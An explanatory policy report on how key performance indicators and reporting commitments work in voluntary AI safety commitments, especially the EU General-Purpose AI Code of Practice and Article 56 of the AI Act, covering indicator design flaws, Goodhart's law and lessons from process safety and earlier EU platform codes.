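# Key performance indicators and reporting in voluntary AI safety commitments, and how reporting duties scale with developer size

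## What voluntary AI safety commitments promise, and what the law asks them to measure

Voluntary AI safety commitments are promises companies make about how they will develop and release AI models, including which dangers they will test for, how they will protect a model from theft, and what they will tell governments and the public. No law requires a company to make them, although a law may back them. Governments began to collect such promises in 2023. Two tools can show whether a company has kept its promises. A key performance indicator (KPI, or indicator) is a stated check or quantity, often with a target, used to judge whether a company has taken an action or whether the action has worked. A reporting commitment is a promise to publish specified information or send it to a regulator, at set times or after specified events.

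Most voluntary AI safety commitments include some form of promise to assess, before releasing a new model, whether it could cause severe harm, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon. If a company releases a model and announces that it ran the assessment, outsiders cannot tell from the announcement whether ten specialists spent three months on the tests or one engineer spent an afternoon, or whether anybody with the power to stop the release read the results. The company may have kept its promise in any of these cases, because the promise does not specify how much testing is required or who must read the results. Someone has to make the promise more specific before anyone can check it.

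### From objective to report

Drafters work in steps, starting with an objective, which is the result the whole document should bring about. Under it they set commitments, which are general promises, and they divide each commitment into measures, the specific actions that meet it. They can then attach an indicator to a measure, and the evidence goes in a report to whoever does the checking.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of 10 July 2025 (the Code) has most of these steps. Commitment 8 of its safety and security chapter covers who inside a company is responsible for severe risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal study of Commitment 8, lists four responsibilities that a company must define and allocate under Measure 8.1: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Roughly, these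 fall to the board that supervises, the managers whose work creates the risk, the specialists who advise and monitor them, and the auditors who check the rest. Measure 8.2 calls for staff, money, information and computing power for the people who hold these responsibilities, and Measure 8.3 calls for a healthy risk culture. The company describes the allocation in its Safety and Security Framework, which also explains how it assesses and limits severe risks across its models. It sends the Framework to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, through a dedicated Commission channel.

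The Code sets no indicator here. A drafter could have written one, for example the share of models on the market for which a named person holds each of the four responsibilities, with a target of 100 per cent. The AI Office could easily count this, and it would reveal a company that had assigned none of the responsibilities, but not one that gave the title of risk owner to somebody with no power to delay a release. It is hard to think of even a flawed indicator for a healthy risk culture. The Commission's study offers a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1 and a set of priorities for each of the three measures. A reader can tick off the items on the checklist, which makes it partly a substitute for an indicator, but no company that signed the Code promised to report against it.

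### Pledges, codes with a law behind them, and statutes

The consequences of breaking a safety commitment depend on its legal backing. A company that breaks a purely voluntary pledge mostly risks bad publicity, though in the United States the Federal Trade Commission can in principle treat a false public promise as a deceptive business practice. A statute binds every company within its scope, whether or not the company ever promised anything. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, for instance, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. A code backed by law falls in between, because companies choose whether to sign it but must meet the underlying legal duties either way.

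This section compares three pledges with the EU's Code. In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight promises to the White House on testing, security and openness, and nine more companies had joined a year later. The text contained no indicators, so researchers have had to write their own. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House? (2025)* breaks each promise into yes-or-no questions. For the promise to help outsiders find and report flaws, one question is whether the company has established bounties, contests or prizes. Each yes scores 1 and each no scores 0, and a company's score for a promise is the average over that promise's questions. This allows 16 companies to be compared. But the companies agreed only to the promises, not to these questions, so a company with a low score can reply that it reads the promise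 differently.

The G7 governments published a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI systems in October 2023, after talks called the Hiroshima Process. It lists eleven actions, and since 2025 the OECD has collected and published companies' voluntary reports on how they follow it. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a framework that states when it would consider a model's risks intolerable.

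The EU Code, by contrast, stems from the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, which provides for codes of practice to fill in duties that it states only in broad terms. The AI Office appointed thirteen independent experts, who wrote the Code through three rounds of consultation. The European Commission counts over 1,400 participants and more than 1,600 written submissions. The chapters on transparency and copyright are meant for every provider of a general-purpose model ("provider" is the Act's word for a company that develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market). The third chapter, on safety and security, concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models.

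### Which models fall under the rules

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into their own products. Because such breadth is hard to measure, the Commission added a rule of thumb in its July 2025 guidelines. According to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, a model generally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations and it can generate text, audio, images or video. A floating-point operation is one step of arithmetic, such as a single multiplication, so the threshold refers to the total amount of calculation used in training.

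The Act uses "systemic risk" to mean the dangers that come with the most capable of these models. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and it must have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or its effects on health, safety, fundamental rights or society at large. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a hundred times the figure in the guidelines. A provider whose model exceeds this threshold may argue that it exceptionally poses no systemic risk, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

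The 10^25 threshold works much like an indicator itself. Training compute is easy to count and stands in for capability, which nobody can count directly, but it becomes a less accurate proxy whenever engineers find ways to get the same capability from less compute. The threshold also applies to the model, not the company. If a firm with forty employees trains a model above it, the model is presumed to have systemic risk, which is awkward when the law also requires duties to fit a company's size.

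Under the EU AI Act, all providers of general-purpose models must document certain information for authorities and for companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content, with some relief for models under free and open-source licences. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the systemic risks, protect the models against attack and theft, and report serious incidents, such as when the AI has led to deaths or a major disruption of critical infrastructure. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the Commission's list of large-scale harms covers incidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, cyberattacks, the manipulation of people, humans losing control of an AI system, and threats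 to fundamental rights.

### What a signature gains

These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, while models already on the market on that date have until August 2027. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties with fines since 2 August 2026. Under the Act, a fine can reach 3 per cent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Signing the Code creates no new legal duties, as the Commission has stressed, but it gives a company a recognised way to show that it meets its existing ones.

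The practical benefit of signing is how the AI Office treats the company afterwards. In its guidance on signing, the European Commission says that its enforcement for signatories will focus on whether they adhere to the Code, and it refers to "increased trust" in companies that are open about their measures. The AI Office also promised that, during the first year, it would treat signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith. The Act also requires the Commission to take a company's commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine.

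A company that does not sign the Code must report its own measures to the AI Office and show how they satisfy the Act, for instance through a gap analysis comparing them with the Code. It may also receive more requests than signatories do for information and for access to its models so that the AI Office can evaluate them. The gap analysis makes the Code a benchmark even for companies that refused to sign it. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents GPAI providers, infers from these requests that the AI Office expects a provider either to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters in some other way.

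The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta did not sign. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. A provider whose models pose no systemic risk can also sign the safety and security chapter if it names the models it will apply it to.

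The Code's first specific objective, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, acknowledges that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the AI Act. A recital to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, likewise states that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity. A company gets that presumption by following a harmonised standard, a technical norm that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. Authorities then start from the assumption that the company complies. A company that adheres to a code can only offer its adherence as an argument for compliance, which the AI Office then weighs. Signatories may also withdraw from the Code at any time.

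### Article 56, clause by clause

If enforcement consists largely of monitoring whether signatories adhere to the Code, it depends a good deal on how easily their adherence can be checked. Article 56(4), (5) and (6) of the Act set out the relevant rules.

Under paragraph 4, the AI Office and the European AI Board, a body of member state representatives, "shall aim to ensure" that codes "clearly set out their specific objectives" and contain "commitments or measures, including key performance indicators as appropriate", to achieve them. They must also aim to ensure that codes take account of the interests of everyone concerned, including the people AI affects.

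In paragraph 4, "shall aim to ensure" requires the AI Office and the Board only to make an effort. It places no duty on companies, so a provider that signs a code without indicators does not breach the paragraph. The words "as appropriate" loosen the clause further, but they apply only to the indicators. A code without indicators might therefore satisfy the paragraph, but a code without clear objectives would not.

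Paragraph 5 covers reporting and places a duty only on the AI Office. The Office shall aim to ensure that participants report to it regularly on how they have implemented their commitments, the measures they have taken, and "their outcomes", including "as measured against the key performance indicators as appropriate". The AI Office must therefore still seek regular reports when a code has no indicators, but there is no common scale for the outcomes. A company can still describe what it did, but outcomes are harder to report because, without an agreed measure, each company picks its own way of showing that a safeguard worked. The AI Office then has to compare accounts that may have little in common.

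The second sentence of paragraph 5 sets a requirement rather than an aim. Indicators and reporting commitments "shall reflect differences in size and capacity between various participants". The sentence defines neither term, so "size" could refer to staff, revenue or computing power, and "capacity" might mean something else, such as technical expertise. It also compares participants with one another instead of setting a threshold, which suggests a sliding scale more than an exemption. Because the sentence covers only indicators and reports, its wording may allow a small developer to send the AI Office a less detailed report on its risk assessment, but does not excuse it from the assessment.

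In the Act's original version, paragraph 6 required the AI Office and the Board to regularly monitor and evaluate whether participants achieved a code's objectives. The July 2026 amendment, which took effect on 27 July according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), gives that task to "the Commission and the Board". Since the AI Office is part of the Commission, the same officials will presumably continue to do the work. Two other changes are more substantive. The Board and the AI Office used to assess jointly whether a code covers the Act's duties, but now the Commission decides and takes "utmost account" of the Board's opinion. The Commission has also lost its power to approve a code by a formal legal act and give it general validity throughout the EU. The amendment did not change paragraphs 4 and 5.

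Read together, the three paragraphs impose a firm duty to monitor but only a soft duty to provide indicators to monitor with. The Commission's study of Commitment 8 goes through the usual methods for interpreting EU law, and those methods do not all give the same answer on whether Article 56 allows a code without indicators. The ordinary meaning of "as appropriate" favours discretion. The surrounding text is less clear, because the sentence on size and capacity seems to assume that indicators will exist but can also be read as applying only if they do. The purpose of the article favours indicators, since evaluators need evidence about whether a code has achieved its objectives. So does the principle of *effet utile*, by which courts prefer a reading that gives a provision some practical effect. The provision on indicators would have little effect if the AI Office could always declare them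 inappropriate.

The law is probably best read as requiring the AI Office to consider indicators seriously and have a reason for leaving them out, but not to include them. The Commission ended up close to this position. An earlier draft of the Code had many indicators and the final version has none, but the Commission's opinion of 1 August 2025 still found the Code adequate. CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* reports that the Commission considered the reporting commitments sufficient for now.

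"For now" means that indicators could return. The AI Office has said that it will review the Code at least every two years, so the first review is due by the summer of 2027. To add indicators, it would have to share the new text with the signatories and invite them to sign again, and any company could decline.

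## How a performance indicator for AI safety is built, and how it can mislead

If the AI Office brings indicators back into the Code, it can start from the 65 in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which independent experts published in December 2024. Sixteen cover copyright and were meant for providers of general-purpose models, although seven of these exempted small and medium-sized companies. The other 49 were meant for providers of models with systemic risk. The drafters called the indicators "preliminary" and asked for comments on them. They attributed the gaps, such as the lack of any indicator for reporting serious incidents, to a shortage of time. None of the 65 remained in the final version, but they show what drafters have to decide when they turn a promise into a number.

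### The parts of an indicator

KPI 12.6.1 concerns model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so the drafters wanted developers to encrypt them, restrict access to them and check the backgrounds of people who handle them. The indicator is the percentage of copies and versions of unreleased weights that have these protections, and its target is 100 per cent.

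A developer calculates the figure by dividing the number of protected copies by the total number of copies. The total is hard to establish. If a researcher has left a copy on a server that nobody listed, it is missing from both numbers, and the developer can report 100 per cent in good faith. The draft partly addresses this with another measure, which commits developers to keep a registry of every device and location that holds weights. The indicator's accuracy therefore depends on the registry, for which the draft has no indicator.

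KPI 12.6.1 also does not specify a measurement period. A developer that moves its weights to a new data centre and takes three weeks to encrypt them there could report 60 per cent or 100 per cent, depending on the day it chooses to measure. The drafters did not specify whose evidence would count. They wanted accredited outsiders to review developers' security often but did not link those reviews to the figure, so the developer's own security team would presumably supply it.

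Every indicator that gives a share depends on what to count, what total to divide it by, what period to cover, what target to set and whose evidence to use. The drafters were most precise about targets, though they gave no reasons for the numbers. In a Model Report, for instance, 75 per cent of the evaluations (tests of what a model can do or tends to do) should have high internal and external validity, which means roughly that the result is sound in the test setting and holds outside it.

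The proposed KPI 10.4.1 measures elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability in a test, for example by giving it tools or better instructions. A developer that does too little elicitation will underestimate the danger. For the highest risk tiers, the engineering hours spent on elicitation should reach 75 per cent of the hours spent on the company's largest internal project outside safety. This target scales with the company, whereas a fixed number of hours might be trivial for one company and impossible for another. It still depends on the developer's timesheets and on what the developer calls a project, so a company could halve its required hours by splitting its largest project into two equal parts.

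### Six kinds of indicator

The drafters call very different things indicators. The table sorts them into six kinds, with an example of each and a way a developer could meet it without making anything safer.

| Kind | Example in the second draft | How a developer could meet it cheaply |
|---|---|---|
| A document exists | KPI 2.1.1: a single approved document sets out the copyright policy | Write a policy that staff ignore |
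| A share reaches a target | KPI 4.1.1: the Framework details procedures for 100% of Commitments 6 to 21 | Describe each procedure in a few lines |
| A count reaches a target | KPI 10.8.1: the developer shares guidance on collecting evidence with 10 relevant parties | Send the same file to ten addresses |
| Something happens in time | KPI 16.2.3: outside assessors get access to a deployed model within 30 days of a formal request | Treat few requests as formal |
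| An assessment is positive | KPI 15.2: assessments of the Framework, and of adherence to it, yield a positive result | Choose a lenient assessor |
| The developer matches its peers | KPI 15.5: the Framework is comparable to those of similar providers | Match a weak field |

Indicators that require a document are the easiest to check, since the AI Office only has to request the file. All sixteen copyright indicators are roughly of this kind, requiring the developer to write something down, publish it or name a person. KPI 2.9.1, for example, requires documentation of the steps a developer has taken against overfitting, which here means training a model so closely on protected works that it reproduces them. But a developer could provide complete documentation for a model that still reproduces whole pages of novels.

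KPI 4.1.1 covers sixteen commitments, so each one is worth 6.25 percentage points. A developer that lacks only a procedure for protecting its weights gets the same score, 93.75 per cent, as one that lacks only a procedure for notifying the AI Office. The indicator is still useful because anyone with the Framework can redo the count in an afternoon and immediately see if a procedure is missing.

Time limits are useful indicators because people outside the developer can often check them. An outside assessor knows when it asked for access and when it got it. Under KPI 21.2, developers would publish their Model Reports within five days of releasing a model on the EU market, and anyone can compare the two dates. But the deadline falls after the release, and the developer may redact commercially sensitive passages, so a report published on time may still be uninformative.

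The indicators that call for a verdict have a different flaw. The drafters explained that the regular adequacy assessment should help developers find out where their practices fall short, yet KPI 15.2 is met only if the result is positive. An assessor who finds a serious problem does what the drafters wanted but causes the developer to miss the indicator. This flaw is worse because the developer's own staff may carry out the assessment. KPI 15.4 calls for a positive assessment by an external auditor but doesn't specify who selects the auditor. KPI 15.3 is better designed because it measures whether the developer deals with problems from one assessment before it releases the model or undergoes the next assessment, whichever comes first.

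Comparing a developer with its peers sets no minimum standard, because if every developer weakens its Framework at the same time, they all remain comparable. The comparison can also be hard to make, as Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) found in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* when they examined what level of hacking ability three developers would treat as dangerous. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on how much extra harm a model would cause, OpenAI's depends on what the model can do, and Anthropic's policy of February 2026 has no threshold for cyberattacks. The same model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. Anterola and colleagues warn that a company can then justify releasing a model quickly while claiming to keep much the same promises as its competitors, which puts pressure on them to do the same.

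### Re-running evaluations: a worked example

Measure 6.4 in the second draft commits developers to reassess a model's risks at least every six months while it is in use. Its two indicators measure the percentage of evaluations that the developer re-runs every six months. The target is 100 per cent for evaluations relevant to the highest risk tier (KPI 6.4.1) and 50 per cent for those relevant to lower tiers (KPI 6.4.2).

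Suppose a developer has eight evaluations for the highest tier and twenty for lower tiers. In six months it re-runs all eight highest-tier evaluations and nine of the others. It meets the target for the highest tier but misses the 50 per cent target for lower tiers, because 9 of 20 is only 45 per cent. One more re-run would meet the target. But the developer can also meet it without any extra testing by retiring two of the eleven evaluations it did not re-run, which leaves 9 of 18.

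Retiring tests might even be the right thing to do. Another measure in the same draft commits developers to review their evaluations at least every six months and to update or drop those that are no longer effective. A test that every new model passes with full marks is a waste of time. The AI Office could therefore receive the same figure of 50 per cent from a developer that dropped two outdated question sets and from one that dropped two tests on which its new model was likely to do alarmingly well.

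A developer's score can also fall because it tested more. If the company in the example writes five new lower-tier evaluations late in the period and runs each once, and if these count towards the total, its score falls from 9 of 20 to 9 of 25, or 36 per cent. A developer can also raise its score by reclassifying evaluations. If it has re-run only seven of its eight top-tier evaluations, it can decide that the eighth belongs to a lower tier and report 7 of 7.

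Drafters could fix most of this by freezing the list of evaluations, and each one's tier, on the first day of the period. A developer that retires two tests in the fifth month would still report 9 of 20, and it could explain each retirement in a sentence. Freezing the list would not account for how much effort each test takes. A multiple-choice quiz that runs overnight counts as much as a study in which volunteers spend weeks on a task with and without the model's help. A developer that needs only half of its lower-tier evaluations will naturally re-run the half that takes the least effort.

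### Goodhart's law

Economists call this kind of failure Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, he observed that a statistical regularity will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces how Keith Hoskin reformulated the remark and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularized it. The best-known version is that a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target.

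*Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) both summarise four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished. In the regressional version, the measure only loosely matches the goal. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. KPI 10.7.1 in the second draft sets a target of 10 per cent of research hours for exploratory safety research, and hours are a similarly rough guide to discoveries.

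The extremal version occurs when somebody pushes a measure beyond the range where it used to work. For example, KPI 10.2.1 has a target of 80 per cent for the share of top-tier evaluations that are state of the art. A developer can raise its share by replacing a few weak tests, and it learns more about its model as a result. But if it deletes every test except its best one, it reaches 100 per cent and learns less.

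In the causal version, the measure and the goal occur together, but the measure does not produce the goal. Well-run companies tend to have written procedures, but writing procedures for Commitments 6 to 21 does not make a company well run. In the adversarial version, someone who understands the rule exploits it, as when a developer retires two inconvenient tests to reach its target.

The damage done by Goodhart's law depends on how the measure differs from the goal. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a simple model, M = G + ξ, where M is the measure, G is the goal and ξ is the discrepancy between them. If the discrepancy follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), the law is weak. For example, if G and ξ are independent and follow the same normal distribution with an average of zero, a developer that scores ten points above the average on M is, on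 average, five points above it on G. The measure exaggerates, but pursuing it still helps. If the discrepancy instead has a thick tail, so that very large values are not especially rare, and that tail is thicker than the goal's, the highest scores come mostly from the discrepancy, and among the top scorers a higher M goes with a lower G.

The most misleading safety indicators are probably those that a developer can raise almost without limit and with almost no effort, such as the number of parties that have received a guidance document. The time an assessor waited for access is a safer indicator, because a developer can distort it only so far before the assessor objects.

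A proxy can also fail when nobody exploits it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives the example of training compute, which the AI Act uses for its 10^25 FLOP threshold.

The Code's drafters knew about these problems. One of their principles was that indicators should be "robust against misspecification or any attempts of circumvention", and they said they were trying to avoid unnecessary proxies. They also expected the AI Office to keep reviewing any indicators that developers might get around. An indicator in the Code would still have been under considerable pressure, because the Commission looks at adherence to the Code when it decides how closely to supervise a company and how large a fine to impose.

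Hopkins (2007), a sociologist who writes about industrial accidents, describes in *Thinking About Process Safety Indicators* how people start to manage an indicator instead of safety when money depends on it. Managers rewarded for the number of people they train can shorten the course, and managers rewarded for closing the action points from an audit can close them carelessly. Hopkins concludes that companies should be very careful about linking pay to measures of activity, because managers can usually increase quantity by lowering quality. Failure rates, especially those of equipment, are harder to manipulate this way.

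### Inputs, processes and outcomes

Hopkins's distinction between activities and failures also matters for AI. An input indicator measures what a developer puts in, such as engineering hours. A process indicator measures whether the developer did what it planned, such as re-running its evaluations on time. An outcome indicator measures the result, such as how often people get past a model's safeguards and obtain instructions for an attack. None of the second draft's 65 indicators counts how often a safeguard failed, in a test or in use. The commitment on safety mitigations, which covers measures such as filtering a model's answers and training it to refuse dangerous requests, has no indicators.

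Chemical plants have dealt with this problem for longer. Britain's workplace safety regulator is the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), and HSE's *Developing process safety indicators* (2006) divides indicators into "leading" ones, which come from routine checks, and "lagging" ones, which reveal that a safeguard has failed. Hopkins shows that the guide applies these terms inconsistently, and he finds it more useful to look at what the indicators count:

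- safety activity, such as the proportion of critical alarms that staff test on schedule;
- failures found in tests, such as the proportion of those alarms that do not work when staff test them;
- failures in use, such as the number of alarms that do not go off when they should.

A plant can test every alarm on time and find that many are broken, so the share of tests done on time doesn't measure how well the alarms work. The AI equivalents would be the share of planned attacks on its own model that a developer carried out, the share of those attacks that succeeded, and the number of successful attacks by real users. The second draft has many indicators of the first type and none of the other two.

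Catastrophes are too rare for a count of them to be a useful indicator, although it would be the simplest one. Hopkins points out that if years can pass without a single event, nobody can calculate a meaningful annual rate, and a single accident does not prove that safety has got worse. Suppose a developer accepts a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe per year, but the true chance is 10 per cent. The probability of five years without a catastrophe is then 0.9 to the power of 5, or about 59 per cent, compared with about 95 per cent if the developer had kept to its limit. Five years without a catastrophe are therefore only about 1.6 times as likely at a developer that keeps to the limit as at one that exceeds it tenfold.

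Waiting for more data is a bad option too. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), some potential harms from AI could be irreversible or very large, which leaves little opportunity to learn from experience. Often only chance determines whether a failure has minor or catastrophic consequences, according to HSE, so a year without harm may simply be due to luck.

Hopkins's solution is to count events that come earlier in the chain leading to a disaster, going back only as far as necessary to find ones that are frequent enough. At a refinery, leaks and spills are a good choice. At an AI company, they might be successful attempts to get past a safeguard, or unauthorised access to a server that holds weights. Events too rare to give a meaningful rate at one plant can still give one across a whole industry, so the AI Office, which receives reports of serious incidents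 from every provider of a model with systemic risk, may be able to see patterns that no single developer could.

Companies also have to choose the right kind of failure to measure. In March 2005 an explosion and fire killed fifteen workers at BP's refinery in Texas City. The site had looked very safe because its rate of recorded injuries, which BP used to set bonuses, was a third of the industry average. The rate improved so much in 2004 that the whole workforce got an extra payment. Three people died at the site that year, but the official injury rate excludes deaths. The number of leaks and spills rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004, and BP recorded this figure but did not reward anybody for improving it. Most refinery injuries come from causes such as falls and vehicles, which have little to do with the risk of an explosion. Similarly, an AI developer could report fewer and fewer offensive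 answers while its models became steadily more useful to somebody planning a cyberattack.

### Numbers that could go either way

Some counts are hard to interpret even if nobody manipulates them. KPI 18.5 in the second draft calls for developers to document the AI-related whistleblower reports they receive, sorted by type of concern. If a company had two reports last year and ten this year, it may be taking more risks, or its employees may have started to trust the people who handle the reports. A count of zero is the most ambiguous, because employees may be content or may be afraid to report.

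There is some evidence that more reports can be a good sign. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed US companies. In an article for Security Magazine, Welch writes that companies with more reports tended to be more profitable, with fewer material lawsuits and lower settlement costs. This is a correlation, and well-managed companies may do better on all of these measures. But it is a reason not to treat a falling number of reports as an improvement.

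The number of internal reports is also small. NAVEX (2026), a company that sells reporting systems, gives a median of 1.65 per 100 employees in 2025, the highest it has recorded. At that rate, a developer with 200 employees would get about three reports a year on all subjects, and perhaps none about AI safety, so a rise from one to three would mean very little.

KPI 18.5 sensibly sets no target for the number of reports. A target for fewer would give managers a reason to discourage reporting, and a target for more would produce trivial reports. The next indicator covers response times, which are easier to judge because a quick reply to a worried employee is nearly always better than a slow one.

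KPI 10.12.3 is less carefully drafted. It measures the share of licensees (companies that use the model under licence) that report actionable evidence collected for the highest risk tiers, with a target of 50 per cent. Read literally, this means a developer would miss the target if its model were so harmless that most licensees had nothing to report. KPI 5.2.2 has a similar problem. It measures the share of a developer's documented departures from rigorous testing that come with a detailed technical description. If a developer cuts corners and documents none of it, the denominator is zero, so the developer has no low score to report.

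### Proposals for better measures

HSE's proposal, "dual assurance", is the simplest to adopt. For each important safeguard, a company chooses one indicator for the activity that keeps it working and another for its failures. An AI developer could report the share of copies of its model weights that it has protected and the number of times hired testers still obtained one. If the first number is perfect and the second is rising, the protections are the wrong ones. This corrects the second draft's bias towards activity, but somebody still has to act on the numbers. Whewell (2012), presenting an offshore regulator's view at a US hearing on safety indicators, warned that even sophisticated indicators will not improve safety on their own, and that their effect depends on how boards and senior managers use them.

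Pairing is more useful when it also accounts for how dangerous the model is. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), most of them at SaferAI, propose this in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. A developer first sets a risk tolerance, a level of risk that it commits not to exceed. It then builds scenarios of how a model could lead to harm and estimates the probability of each step, if necessary by surveying experts. From these it derives key risk indicators, which are measurable signs of danger (usually the model's score on a set of tasks), and key control indicators, which are measurable signs that safeguards are working. Each indicator has a threshold, and if the model reaches the risk threshold, the safeguards must reach the control threshold.

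The paper gives an explicitly fictional example. If a model solves 60 per cent of the tasks in Cybench, a benchmark of hacking exercises, the developer must maintain security level 3 to keep the risk of causing $500 million in economic damage below 1 per cent a year. The benchmark score, the security level and the risk limit are linked, so setting any two determines the third. A developer with a more dangerous model therefore needs better safeguards or has to admit that it is accepting more risk.

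Campos and colleagues suggest control indicators for three areas. For containment, which means preventing theft of the model, they accept externally audited security levels in place of a continuous measure. For deployment, a developer could measure how easily testers bypass the safeguards, or how many interactions per month involve someone who has bypassed them. The third area, assurance, means positive evidence that a model capable of causing harm will not do so. As of early 2025, nobody had demonstrated a method that provided strong assurance of this kind for large language models.

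Similarly, one of the Code's drafting principles was that a developer whose model reaches a certain capability should put certain mitigations in place, and that indicators should track these. But KPI 4.3.1, which comes closest to this, is the percentage of risk tiers for which the Framework either describes mitigations or states that none exist yet. A developer could score 100 per cent by stating for every tier that no mitigations exist yet. Under the rule of Campos and colleagues, by contrast, a developer that cannot reach the required level of control has to pause development.

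The proposal by Campos and colleagues supplies the missing connection between danger and safeguards. It also makes the developer state how much risk it finds acceptable, which they found no developer had done explicitly. It still uses the Cybench score as a proxy for the danger of real cyberattacks, and they concede that linking the two in numbers remains difficult. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) treat this as unsolved in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a review whose first author was a vice-chair in the drafting of the Code. They write that developers use capability thresholds as a proxy for risk and compare their models against different baselines.

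Two papers from 2026 try to put more numbers into the thresholds. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* argues that a threshold becomes more specific and easier to test as it combines more elements. It uses Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked probabilities that analysts update as evidence comes in. The networks mainly make thresholds less vague, because readers can see which assumptions led to each conclusion and dispute them.

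Anterola and colleagues want a common minimum for all developers, measured in the same way. For cyberattacks, they calculate expected harm by multiplying the number of attempts per year by the chance that each succeeds and by the harm that a success causes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, that 2 per cent succeed and that each success costs $5 million, so the expected harm is $100 million. If an AI model increases the attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3 per cent, the expected harm rises to $225 million, of which the model has added $125 million. The calculation then accounts for how the developer releases the model. Limiting access to vetted customers lowers the figure, while publishing the weights can raise it, since users can then remove the safeguards.

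An attack usually has several steps, and the attacker has to get through them all, so the chance of success is itself a product of the chances at each step. With ten steps, an attack succeeds about 35 per cent of the time if the chance at each step is 90 per cent, and about 60 per cent of the time if it is 95 per cent. A modest improvement on a benchmark of single tasks could therefore correspond to a large increase in danger. This is a good reason to use tests that cover a whole attack, such as the simulated 32-step break-in to a corporate network that Anterola and colleagues use as evidence of capability.

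Such a method would make developers' promises comparable, which KPI 15.5 did not do, but its inputs are weak. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Victims reported only $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024. The attack volumes, success rates and release factors are the paper's illustrative assumptions. An indicator based on them would look more exact than it is, and a developer could dispute every input.

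For AI that automates AI research, where no single path leads to harm, Anterola and colleagues propose measuring whether a model breaks the established trend in the rate of AI progress. For biological weapons, they tried the same calculation as for cyberattacks and decided the evidence was too limited to support any number.

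## What happened when earlier EU codes used indicators: disinformation and hate speech

The EU had already tried indicators in two voluntary codes for online platforms before experts began drafting them for AI models. Under the Code of Practice on Disinformation, which the AI code's drafters named as an influence, companies measure their own performance and report the figures. Under the 2016 code on illegal hate speech, outside organisations sent the platforms test notices and tallied the outcomes.

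### How the disinformation code turns promises into reports

Platforms and advertising associations signed the first version of the disinformation code in 2018. Regulators and researchers criticised it for having no indicators. According to EDMO (2024), a European network of researchers and fact-checkers, the European Commission asked in 2021 for two kinds of indicator. Service-level indicators would measure the results of each company's policies, and structural indicators would measure the code's overall effect on disinformation in the EU.

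*But did they really?* (Mündges and Park, 2024) counts 44 commitments and 128 measures in the strengthened 2022 version. Most measures have qualitative reporting elements, which are questions that a company answers in writing. Many also have service level indicators (SLIs), which are figures, often broken down by country. Under the commitment to give researchers access to data, for example, a company describes its funding for an independent body that vets researchers and reports the number of research projects that received data. The large platforms all fill in the same template. The European Commission said in 2023 that it had 152 items, although the Commission's own breakdown of 111 written answers and 42 numbers adds up to 153.

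The disinformation code's indicators have almost no targets, unlike those in the AI code's second draft. The current text, the European Union's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025), commits platforms to report how many misleading ads they removed, but not to remove a given number. This is sensible, since nobody knows how many such ads exist, and a quota would encourage platforms to delete lawful ones. But without a target, a figure is meaningful only when compared with the company's earlier figures or another company's, so everyone has to count in the same way. When the code came out, the campaign group Avaaz complained in *EU Disinformation Code* that several indicators did not specify which numbers the platforms had to supply.

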